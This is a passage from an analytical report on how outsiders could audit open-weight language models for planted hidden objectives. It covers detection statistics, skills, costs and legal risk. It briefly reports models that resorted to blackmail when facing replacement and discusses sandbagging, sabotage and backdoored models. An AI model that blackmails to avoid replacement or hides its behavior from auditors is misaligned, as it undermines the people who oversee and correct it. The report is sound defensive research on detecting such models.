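A small trial gives only a rough answer. If she catches four of seven planted behaviors, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. False alarms are also hard to measure. If she tests n clean models and accuses none, the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

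1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner for planted triggers caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor who wants to show at the same confidence that her false-alarm rate is below 10 percent needs 29 clean models without a false alarm.

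The alarm threshold also affects the result. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an agent audit 13 fine-tuned models 20 times each and give them risk scores from 0 to 10. Eight of the models had learned to give harmful answers, often only to requests in a certain form, such as a secret code. The other five had ordinary training.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models caught with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
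|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model and its original | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All the tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only ask questions did hardly better than guessing, and many outsiders can do little more than ask questions. When the agent had all the tools, accepting one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models raised successful detections from 10 to 90 out of 160. A single unlucky audit can therefore make a method look useless or excellent. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors to real weaknesses that ordinary fine-tuning accidentally caused.

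Detectors often flag clean models by mistake. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on planted behaviors, describes clean models with a "natural vulnerability" that looks like a planted one and often sets off false alarms.

### What a result is worth

Even with known error rates, the meaning of a result depends on how common planted objectives are. Let π be the share of models that have one, d the chance that an audit catches it, and f the chance that a clean model raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a planted objective after each result:

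after an alarm: πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

after a clean result: π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Nobody knows π for models on public download sites. Suppose it is 5 percent and f is 10 percent. For d, AuditBench gives a high figure of 58 percent for the best tool and a low figure of 22 percent for the average tool on the hardest models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would have a planted objective and 950 would not.

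| | Audit catches 58% | Audit catches 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, alarm | 29 | 11 |
| Planted, no alarm | 21 | 39 |
| Clean, alarm | 95 | 95 |
| Clean, no alarm | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a planted objective after an alarm | 23% | 10% |
| Chance of a planted objective after a clean result | 2.4% | 4.4% |

With the weaker audit, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a hidden objective only from 5 to 4.4 percent. A small firm that advertised its assistant as "audited for hidden objectives" on that basis would tell its customers almost nothing. A clean result from the stronger audit cuts the chance roughly in half, which is useful but far from proof that the model has no hidden objective.

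An alarm is more informative, but most alarms from either audit are false, so findings are worth checking. Suppose a real planted behavior passes the checks 90 percent of the time and a false alarm passes 10 percent of the time. Passing the checks then raises the chance of a planted objective from 23 to 73 percent after an alarm from the stronger audit, and from 10 to 51 percent after one from the weaker audit.

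Repeating a clean audit provides limited extra evidence, because the same method tends to miss the same behaviors. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent nearly always found the animal-welfare behavior but rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. When a method rarely finds a behavior, ten clean runs are little more informative than one. A different method or a different list of suspected behaviors would add more evidence.

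A clean result is much stronger evidence when the auditor tests a specific suspicion. If the phone buyer's assistant favored one maker 65 percent of the time, her 200 questions would reveal it about 99 times in 100. If she initially put the chance of a preference that strong at 5 percent, a clean result would lower it to well below 1 percent. The test covers only preferences that appear in ordinary shopping questions, and it would miss a weaker preference of 60 percent about one time in five.

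### Why real products may be harder to audit

The figures of 58 and 22 percent may be too generous. AuditBench allows the agent ten guesses and doesn't require it to decide whether the model has a hidden behavior. All 56 models have one, so the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate, and the 10 percent used above is an assumption.

The test models are also narrow fine-tunes, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may be easier to audit than models whose behaviors developed gradually during broader training. A commercial assistant has many unplanned quirks, which can hide a planted preference or be mistaken for one.

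A method that works on one kind of planted behavior can fail on another. Microsoft's scanner relies on poisoned models repeating some of their training examples when they generate text without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the obsession.

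Some real behaviors may be easier to find than the planted ones, because most developers don't train their models to deceive auditors. The same paper also examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released for public use. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out most among the groups tested, which the paper attributes to deliberate censorship added after pretraining. But many people already suspected censorship in Chinese models, so this case is weak evidence of how likely an audit is to find a preference that nobody has thought to look for.

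## The people who can do this work outside AI labs

Most of the software for an audit is free, so outsiders mainly lack practice. They have to notice when a script reads the wrong layer, choose comparisons that could prove them wrong, and decide whether an odd result means anything. Learning to do this takes anywhere from a day to years, depending on the skill.

### Four levels of skill

| Level | Example | Time for someone who already programs in Python |
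|---|---|---|
| Running a published notebook | Print the top features of a sentence in Gemma 2 2B | About a day |
| Adapting it to a new model | Run Diff Mining on an obscure fine-tuned version of a Mistral model | At least six weeks full-time |
| Designing an audit | Choose the suspects, prompts, control models and thresholds | About four months full-time |
| Defending the conclusions | Answer a developer who disputes the finding | A year or more |

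The times in the middle two rows are based on records from training programs. The other two are guesses, because no program seems to measure those abilities.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that trains people for technical AI safety work, asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. These are the averages for the 26 people who finished in June 2026, with their ratings of their own skill out of 10.

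| Subject, one week each | Weeks of self-study | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Language models and interpretability | 2.4 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 1.3 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

An auditor could skip reinforcement learning, which leaves 6.3 weeks, or about 250 hours at 40 hours a week. A hobbyist with ten free hours a week would need about six months.

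The interpretability week covers many of the white-box tools used in an audit, including TransformerLens, linear probes, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. In the evaluation week, participants write tests and build agents, partly with Inspect, the framework that Petri runs on. Participants thought this week's material would be the quickest to learn alone. This helps people outside AI labs, because organized questioning worked better than white-box tools on AuditBench.

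The estimates are probably too low for most outsiders. ARENA chose its 26 participants from 571 applicants through a coding test and interviews, and twelve of them had a doctorate or were working toward one. Some still reached only about half of the interpretability material. Participants in the previous two courses estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 3.2 and 3.5 weeks. The skill ratings also measure confidence, which a week of guided exercises may raise faster than ability.

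Many people who start ARENA's curriculum alone won't finish it. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time program that teaches the curriculum in weekly Saturday sessions. The 19 participants who answered put their chance of completing it without the program at 41.8 percent on average, and nine of them put it at 30 percent or less. A hobbyist can still get the exercises for free and join ARENA's online group for people studying alone.

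Unlike course exercises, an audit of a real model has no known solution. Some ARENA participants asked for more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including guidance on baselines and statistical significance. An auditor needs both to tell a planted preference from one that every model shares.

People usually learn to design a study by doing one with a mentor. MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, gave its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks for this, and its summer program lasted twelve. With the 6.3 weeks of study, that makes 16 to 18 weeks, or about four months.

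That is close to a minimum, because about 2,200 people applied to MATS for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and many of those admitted presumably already had research experience. MATS reports that 75 percent of the fellows who stayed for an extension after the spring 2024 program published results, counting blog posts and code as well as papers.

Some supervised projects are close to audits. Fellows at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. But the fellows had a lab's help and were looking for behavior that the models displayed fairly openly.

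Training alone doesn't prepare someone to defend a verdict. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game were professionals, and they accused all three honest models. None of these programs reports how often its graduates reach the right verdict on a model with a known answer. A newsroom or firm hiring an auditor should therefore ask how she did in blind trials and give her answer more weight than her coursework.

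### How many people there are

Nobody has counted the people outside AI labs who could audit a model for a hidden objective. Existing counts cover broader groups, and many people appear in more than one.

Conference attendance is a measure of interest in interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. A regional workshop in August 2026 had nearly 300 attendees and over 100 submissions, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). These figures include beginners and company staff, and some people probably went to both events.

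Staff numbers are a better guide to who does this work for a living. An informal count in September 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, including those at AI labs. Nine groups outside the labs that specialize in interpretability had 82 people between them. These are the estimates for some of the outside organizations most relevant to auditing:

| Organization | Main subject | Technical safety staff |
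|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluations | 50 |
| METR | Evaluations | 31 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | 29 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations | 19 |
| FAR.AI | Several | 15 |
| Transluce | Interpretability | 15 |
| David Bau's group at Northeastern University | Interpretability | 12 |
| EleutherAI | Language model safety | 5 |
| Decode Research | Interpretability | 2 |

The count relied on organizations' websites and left out most academics who study the same questions without calling their work AI safety. It could also be wrong about the groups it included. For example, it listed 10 people at a center at Berkeley, but a member puts the number at about 18. Most of the people in the table work on other problems, such as measuring dangerous abilities or building products.

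Perhaps a few hundred people outside the labs could adapt a published method to a new model. Far fewer have practiced finding a flaw that someone else hid in a model. The blue team in the sandbagging game, for example, had only three or four members.

Training programs add to the supply each year, but their figures don't show how many people can audit models. MATS trained 446 fellows in its first four years, a total that covers all its subjects, including governance. SPAR, a program that matches learners with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on detecting the internal signs of deception in a model and another on screening orders for synthetic DNA. EleutherAI accepted 142 people to a summer research program, and 99 were still active at the end.

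Each of these programs either turns away most applicants or attracts more than it expected. ARENA had about 22 applicants for every graduate, and EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received over 500. Many people probably apply to several of these programs, but the number of trained auditors seems to depend more on the number of places and mentors than on interest.

The people who can do this work are also concentrated in a few cities. ARENA, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are in London, MATS is mainly in Berkeley and London, and Northeastern University is in Boston. The MATS autumn program accepted remote fellows only in exceptional cases. A newsroom elsewhere would have to work with an auditor remotely, which is practical for the computing but makes it harder to find the right person.

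A civil-society group could copy a course that Northeastern University taught in spring 2026. Each team combined a doctoral student from another field with machine-learning students and a mentor from Bau's group, and studied how language models represent concepts from that field. An organization that has watched one industry for years could take the doctoral student's place and supply the list of likely beneficiaries and triggers, and the machine-learning students would write the code. The students would get a research project, so the organization might not have to pay market rates.

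### Competition from the labs

AI labs recruit from the same small pool. MATS fellows in autumn 2026 received $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, while labs often advertise research salaries of several hundred thousand dollars. Few non-profits can match those salaries. The fellowship also provided $8,000 a month for computing, enough for nearly 1,800 hours on an H100 at Nebius's price. Fellows who leave to work alone lose that budget and their mentors.

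It is unclear how many trained people the labs hire. In 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of the fellows who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. Over 200 alumni were at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but that figure does not separate lab employees from the rest.

A 2025 MATS alumni survey might have separated them, but its results are hard to use. They list 94 percent of one group of 18 respondents at AI safety organizations and 100 percent at frontier labs, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the table contains an error. The survey also includes only alumni who chose to answer.

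Older figures are more encouraging for outsiders. According to MATS, 33 percent of the fellows who took the extension were doing independent research about five months after the spring 2024 program. Independent researchers are the most likely to take on a few weeks of auditing for a small organization. But some alumni stop working on safety. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

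Of the 26 ARENA graduates of June 2026, six had a full-time AI safety position before the course began, and fourteen more were applying for jobs or already in a hiring process. ARENA doesn't say how many of these jobs were at labs. If a civil-society group spends six months training its only programmer, she may get a better offer soon afterwards, so the group should have her write down her methods as she goes.

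People also leave AI labs to work outside them. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, and it has probably helped thousands of people outside the labs. One person who leaves a lab and builds tools can help outside auditors more than a whole class of new graduates can.

### Ties between auditors and labs

People outside AI labs have invented some of the best auditing methods. *Diff Mining* lists no employer or university for its first author, Greg Kocher, who conceived the method, wrote the code and ran most of the experiments.

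Kocher also had a good deal of help. SPAR provided funding and resources. He built the method inside the diffing-toolkit, which Julian Minder and Clément Dumas had already written. Both advised him throughout, and Minder wrote substantial parts of the paper. Minder and Dumas are university researchers with support from MATS, and they had developed the Activation Difference Lens with Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind.

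The labs also influence the test models and the graders. The cat-loving model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* comes from subliminal learning research that Anthropic describes as a project by its fellows. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the investigator in both papers, and a smaller OpenAI model graded its answers.

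Who wrote or funded a method's code matters little for judging the method, because anyone can run public code on a model with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw.

A verdict on a real model is harder to check, because readers can't see which suspicions the auditor dropped or which prompts she never tried. An auditor has a reason to look less hard at a developer's models if she hopes to work there, and harder if she works for a competitor. Neither motive is known to have distorted an outside audit of an open-weight model, but there have been very few such audits.

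A realistic rule would require the auditor to have no ties to the developer of the model she is examining, or to anyone she suspects the model of serving. Requiring independence from every lab would exclude most of the people who know how to do this work. Someone with a mentor at Google could audit a Mistral model for the phone buyer, but should leave Google's Gemma models to others. Along with her results, the auditor should publish her funding, her mentors and any job applications to AI companies, so that readers can judge her independence.

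The same rule should apply to the language models she uses as investigators and judges. If she is auditing gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI made, she shouldn't rely on another OpenAI model alone to decide whether its answers look biased. Judging the answers again with another company's model costs little.

### Whether AI assistants can replace the missing skill

A hobbyist can now ask an AI assistant to do much of what ARENA teaches, such as finding a layer's name, rewriting a script for a new library version or explaining an error message. The optimistic view is that this makes the months of training unnecessary, so anyone who suspects a model of having a hidden objective could rent a machine and audit it.

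People are giving these tools bigger jobs. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimates that the typical task became about 25 percent more valuable over those seven months, based on comparable freelance job postings. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a task's value is weak evidence that the agent did it correctly.

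The independent student who found 43 features in the rebuilt auditing-game model worked with two AI assistants. One person finished the main analysis for a few dollars, which would have been unlikely a few years ago. But even with the assistants' help, the student published code that ran a different statistical test from the one described in the text.

Agents can also interpret results well if someone prepares the work. The researchers gave detailed instructions to the GPT-5 investigator that did so well with the Activation Difference Lens. They told it to form hypotheses from the decoded tokens and steered answers, test them by questioning both models, and then reconsider. They also warned it that the behavior might be subtle or hidden. An expert had therefore already designed part of the investigation. For a routine comparison with a base model, outsiders may only need to copy those instructions.

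Research published in 2026 gives reason to doubt the agents' judgment on less routine work. The AuditBench agent often followed false leads, and in Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage exercise, a human reader had to catch two of the three saboteurs. The judge used by Kocher and colleagues was inconsistent even at the simpler job of deciding which tokens are relevant to a topic, so they shuffled each list, had the judge read it three times and averaged the results.

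Small errors also add up over a long analysis. Suppose an audit has ten steps, an assistant gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole analysis is right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

An experienced auditor would catch some of the mistakes because she knows roughly what the numbers should look like, but a beginner may miss them when the program runs and the summary sounds confident.

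Some of this evidence may already be out of date, because the AuditBench agent ran on a small model and a stronger one would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. There seems to be no published trial that compares beginners with and without assistants on a model with a known answer, so we don't know how far assistants make up for a beginner's inexperience.

For now, the skeptical view is more convincing for the upper two levels of skill. Assistants can probably cut the time needed to adapt a method to a new model from weeks to days, because a script that reads the wrong layer usually fails a simple check, such as reconstructing the activations. But no such check exists for a badly chosen comparison, and an assistant asked to explain why a feature is suspicious will normally produce an explanation even when nothing about the feature is suspicious.

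The phone buyer can test for this by giving her assistant the results from two fine-tuned models, the one she suspects and one she has no reason to suspect, under neutral names such as "model A" and "model B". She should request each report in a separate conversation, so that the assistant can't compare the results and guess which model worries her. If both reports describe a hidden preference with equal confidence, she should ignore the interpretations and go back to counting how often each model recommends the phone.

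## Budgets for a hobbyist, a civil-society group and a small firm

Most of the cost of an outside audit is people's time. In the plans below, GPU rental and API fees are about a twentieth of the total for a civil-society group and a sixth for a small firm.

| | Hobbyist | Civil-society group | Small firm, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14-billion-parameter assistant | 70-billion-parameter assistant built on Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion parameters |
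| Hardware | Her own RTX 4090 | Two rented H100s | Eight rented H200s |
| Card-hours (assumed) | 40 | 250 | 2,220 |
| GPU bill | $5 for electricity | $1,125 | $12,000 |
| API fees | $150 | $600 | $1,100 |
| Person-hours (assumed) | 60 | 370 | 680 |
| Value of that time | $1,800, unpaid | $34,200 | $68,000 |
| Total | $1,955 | $35,925 | $81,100 |

GPU costs use the Nebius rental prices given earlier, and API fees assume caching. The person-hours are the least reliable estimates. For comparison, Taylor and colleagues gave their blue team 160 hours to examine five models, and the team still got four of them wrong. The plans count the hobbyist's time at $30 an hour, about what a MATS fellow receives, and a specialist's or engineer's time at $100 an hour.

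### The hobbyist

The phone buyer asks her assistant the 200 brand-swap questions and samples 1,000 user messages, 1,000 completions and 1,000 prefills. She runs Diff Mining against the base model and an unrelated fine-tuned version. She then runs an investigator agent and tries 100 of her own Petri seeds on her assistant and on a similar one.

She calibrates with the seven AuditBench Qwen models that clearly show their planted behavior, plus seven clean copies that a friend fine-tunes on a rented H100 for less than $3.

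| API use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sixteen agent runs on her assistant | $7 |
| 100 Petri seeds on two assistants | $41 |
| Sixteen agent runs on each of 14 calibration models | $98 |
| Reading sampled text and comparing answers | $4 |

A hobbyist who skips calibration, which costs almost twice as much as the rest of the API work, won't know how often her method flags a clean model. Even if she tests seven clean models and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 35 percent, so she shouldn't accuse anyone based on the open-ended search alone.

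Her brand-swap test can support a narrower claim about whether this file favors one maker when answering ordinary shopping questions. She can't rule out a preference on a subject she didn't think to test, or show that anyone planted the one she found.

If her assistant had 70 billion parameters, renting two H100s for twelve hours would cost $108. If she first had to learn the material, the 250 hours of study would be worth $7,500 at $30 an hour, nearly four times as much as the audit.

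### The civil-society group

The group pays a specialist for six weeks of work and has someone else check it.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted specialist | 240 hours at $100 | $24,000 |
| The group's own staff | 80 hours at $40 | $3,200 |
| Outside reviewer | 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 |
| Lawyer, before publication | 10 hours at $300 | $3,000 |
| GPU rental | 250 H100-hours at $4.50 | $1,125 |
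| API fees | With caching | $600 |

The staff use their knowledge of the subject to name five possible beneficiaries and four triggers. The specialist runs 400 Petri conversations on the suspect model and 400 on Meta's original, compares the two models with Diff Mining, and applies Goodfire's free autoencoder to any strange answers.

The reviewer prepares the calibration set and keeps the answer key. The 43 models in the set are the 14 in AuditBench's hardest class and 29 clean fine-tuned versions of Llama. The AuditBench models are adapters, so one loaded copy of Llama can run them all. If the specialist spends two hours on each model, calibration takes 86 hours and costs $8,600 in fees, compared with about $750 for GPUs and API calls.

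If none of the 29 clean models sets off an alarm, the group can show a false-alarm rate below 10 percent. Its detection rate may be low. At the 22 percent success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues measured for their agent on this class, the specialist would find about three of the 14. The group should publish its detection rate beside any clean result, because readers will otherwise assume that the audit would have caught a hidden loyalty.

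If a positive finding survived review, the group could publish an accusation that the model is biased toward a named beneficiary, along with the error rates. It still couldn't see the training data or prove intent, and a negative result would be only weak evidence against bias toward beneficiaries missing from the staff's list.

### The small firm

The firm audits Mistral Large 4 before building a product on it, then repeats the audit after each of three new releases during the year.

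| Item | First audit | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at $100 an hour | 400 hours, $40,000 | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Outside reviewer | 40 hours, $4,000 | None |
| H200 rental at $5.40 an hour | 1,500 card-hours, $8,100 | 240 card-hours, $1,300 |
| API fees | $500 | $200 |
| Total | $52,600 | $9,500 |

The engineers test the model with their product's real system prompt and train an autoencoder on each of two layers. Goodfire judged that a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions of tokens for this, while tens of millions can be enough for a small model. At Goodfire's speed, recording one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens takes one eight-GPU machine 60 hours and costs $2,600. The plan allows for one failed attempt.

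Inefficient software would cost the small firm far more than a failed attempt. Goodfire's system finishes in six hours on ten machines, but the company estimates that a more naive approach would take closer to a week on the same hardware. Renting ten such machines from Nebius costs about $72,600 a week. The small firm also needs storage for the activations, which filled 33 TB after compression, unless it trains the autoencoders as the activations arrive.

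If work on the autoencoders takes 160 of the engineers' 400 hours, it costs about $21,300, or 40 percent of the first audit. That expense is hard to justify routinely, so a firm should leave the autoencoders out unless questioning the model reveals several odd behaviors.

Repeat audits are cheaper because the test questions and scripts already exist. The engineers can also compare each new release with the one they audited before, which is a better reference than most outsiders have. They should still ask the original questions, because the comparison could miss a preference that both releases share. If the old autoencoders reconstruct the new release's activations poorly, new ones add at least $2,600.

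After a clean audit, the firm can tell customers that the tests it lists found no preference in this file, at this precision and with this product's instructions. It can't give error rates for models of this size, because AuditBench only covers models up to 70 billion parameters. It also couldn't easily make its own test models, because the weights nearly fill eight H200s and training would need a second machine.

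### Free labor and larger models

| | As planned | If all labor is free | If the model is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $1,955 | $155 | $2,380 |
| Civil-society group | $35,925 | $1,725 | $48,300 |
| Small firm | $81,100 | $13,100 | $189,000 |

The last column assumes that the compute needed grows in proportion to model size, which is pessimistic for mixture-of-experts models. It also assumes that the hobbyist rents two H200s and the group rents eight. Only the firm's budget becomes mostly GPU spending, at 63 percent of the total.

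No open-weight model with ten trillion parameters seems to exist yet. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Its download size is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is too big for eight H200s but fits on sixteen. Using sixteen would roughly double the firm's GPU bill and bring its total for the year to $93,000.

Shopping around for GPUs saves little compared with the cost of the specialist's time. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median prices for November 2026 of $3.92 for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200, about 13 to 15 percent below Nebius's. Those prices would save the group roughly $145, whereas the audit would cost $24,000 more if the specialist needed twice as long.

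With volunteers, almost any organization could therefore afford a serious audit of a 70-billion-parameter model. But six weeks of unpaid work is a lot to ask of a skilled auditor, and the group would still have to pay an independent reviewer or persuade one to work for free.

### Grants and security audits

The group's plan costs about as much as a typical small grant for AI safety work. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that supports many independent researchers, paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 per grant. The fund accepted 37 percent of applications, and its median response time was 29 days. Over the next eleven months, 25 grantees who asked for anonymity received an average of $31,600, based on the total that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report.

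More recent grants on Manifund include $20,000 for Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests, and $41,000 for a study of models' offensive cyber abilities. Several other projects received $100,000 each. The cost of a single audit would fall within this range, but few grants of this size would cover the firm's costs for a whole year.

Larger programs offer more money but are more competitive. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million fund that chose 60 projects from over 800 applications in its first round. The three projects it highlights concern new theory and training methods, so a proposal to audit one existing model might look out of place. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Leading AI developers also helped found the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million, according to Frontier Model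 Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A group that takes money from either fund should avoid auditing its funders' models, or at least disclose the connection prominently.

Many digital-rights and consumer groups would have to raise money specifically for an audit. At the assumed staff rate of $40 an hour, an employee costs $83,000 a year, so one audit costs more than two-fifths of that. A group with five employees might be able to afford an audit of a model its members depend on, but probably not of every new version.

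Software security audits are the closest established service to a model audit. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, arranges for specialist firms to examine widely used free software for vulnerabilities. OSTIF reports that ten audits Amazon Web Services paid for in 2022 and 2023 cost an average of $74,000 and led to fixes for 19 serious vulnerabilities.

Commercial auditors of smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain, charge more than the $100 an hour used here. TechBullion reports that two leading firms charge about $25,000 per engineer per week, or $625 an hour. Paying the specialist and the reviewer that rate would raise the cost of the civil-society plan about fivefold, to $183,000. The $100 rate therefore applies to a researcher willing to work cheaply, and prices in a commercial market for model audits might be much higher. Prices for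 repeat audits look more similar, since Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* gives $5,000 to $20,000 for rechecking a contract after repairs, and the small firm's repeat audits cost $9,500.

Customers may not pay as much for a model audit as for a security audit. A security auditor can usually show the flaw in the code, and the developer can fix it and have someone verify the fix. A model auditor gives the buyer a statistical finding about behavior, with a considerable chance of having missed something.

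### Sharing the cost

Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same file, which a checksum can confirm, so one audit can serve them all. If 1,000 users relied on the group's audit, it would cost $36 per user. Users who fine-tune the model, round its weights to 4 bits or add unusual instructions would have to test their own version.

This creates an incentive to wait for someone else to pay. OSTIF deals with the same problem in free software by splitting costs between funders and publishing the results. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a $2.8 million program that year, with 10 funders, 8 auditing firms and 13 percent spent on overhead. Forty-nine projects benefited from direct security reviews. Its *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) says that since 2021 OSTIF has audited 48 percent of the projects in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after much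 of the software that runs data centers.

The same budget would pay for about 68 audits a year on the civil-society plan, probably enough to cover the most popular open-weight assistants. The audits would take specialists and reviewers about 19,000 hours, or the full-time work of nine to ten people. That seems achievable, even though only a few hundred people outside the labs could adapt the methods.

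Sharing GPUs would save much less, because the group spends only 3 percent of its budget on them. Sharing autoencoders would help mostly with very large models. Ten firms could split the $21,300 cost of an autoencoder for Mistral Large 4 and pay about $2,100 each. Goodfire has already trained one for Kimi K2 Thinking, and publishing it would save outsiders from repeating the work.

Shared autoencoders also leave all their users with the same blind spots, so a second set from another source is worth having. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the vector passed between layers, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project by independent researchers, also includes autoencoders trained on the outputs of two components inside each layer.

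Auditors could share an archive of the prompts, comparison answers and failed leads from each audit, so that the next auditor doesn't start from nothing. Calibration models are harder to share. Each auditor has to take the test herself because it partly measures her judgment, and she can't take it blind once the answer key is public. A pooled fund could keep the key private and add new models regularly. It should also keep some of its questions private, since a dishonest developer could train its next release to pass the published ones.

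### Licenses and legal exposure

Licenses for the largest open models mostly restrict big businesses. The Kimi K2 license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, but very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2". Willison explains that a company offering models as a service needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million a year. Neither condition would stop a hobbyist, a civil-society group or a small firm, but the second could affect a commercial cloud provider that wanted to host K3 for auditors.

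Much of the legal debate about outside testing concerns models that run on a company's own servers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called for legal and technical protection for independent evaluators as a minimum. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged independent evaluation.

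HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with security researchers, published a standard promise that companies can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. It builds on a US policy change four years earlier, when, according to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. HackerOne's promise is voluntary, so it helps only with companies that adopt it.

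An auditor who runs downloaded weights on her own or a rented machine avoids most of this problem, because she isn't testing the developer's servers. She still has to follow the model's license and the terms of any hosted model she uses to investigate it. Publishing is the greater risk, because a developer could sue over an accusation that it planted a preference, and defending even a weak lawsuit could cost far more than the audit. The group's $3,000 legal budget pays a lawyer to check that the measurements support every claim in the report.

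The small firm's risk comes from what it tells customers. If it advertises a model as free of hidden objectives and a customer later loses money because of one, the audit report would show that the firm knew its tests could miss one. The firm would be safer publishing which tests it ran and their results.
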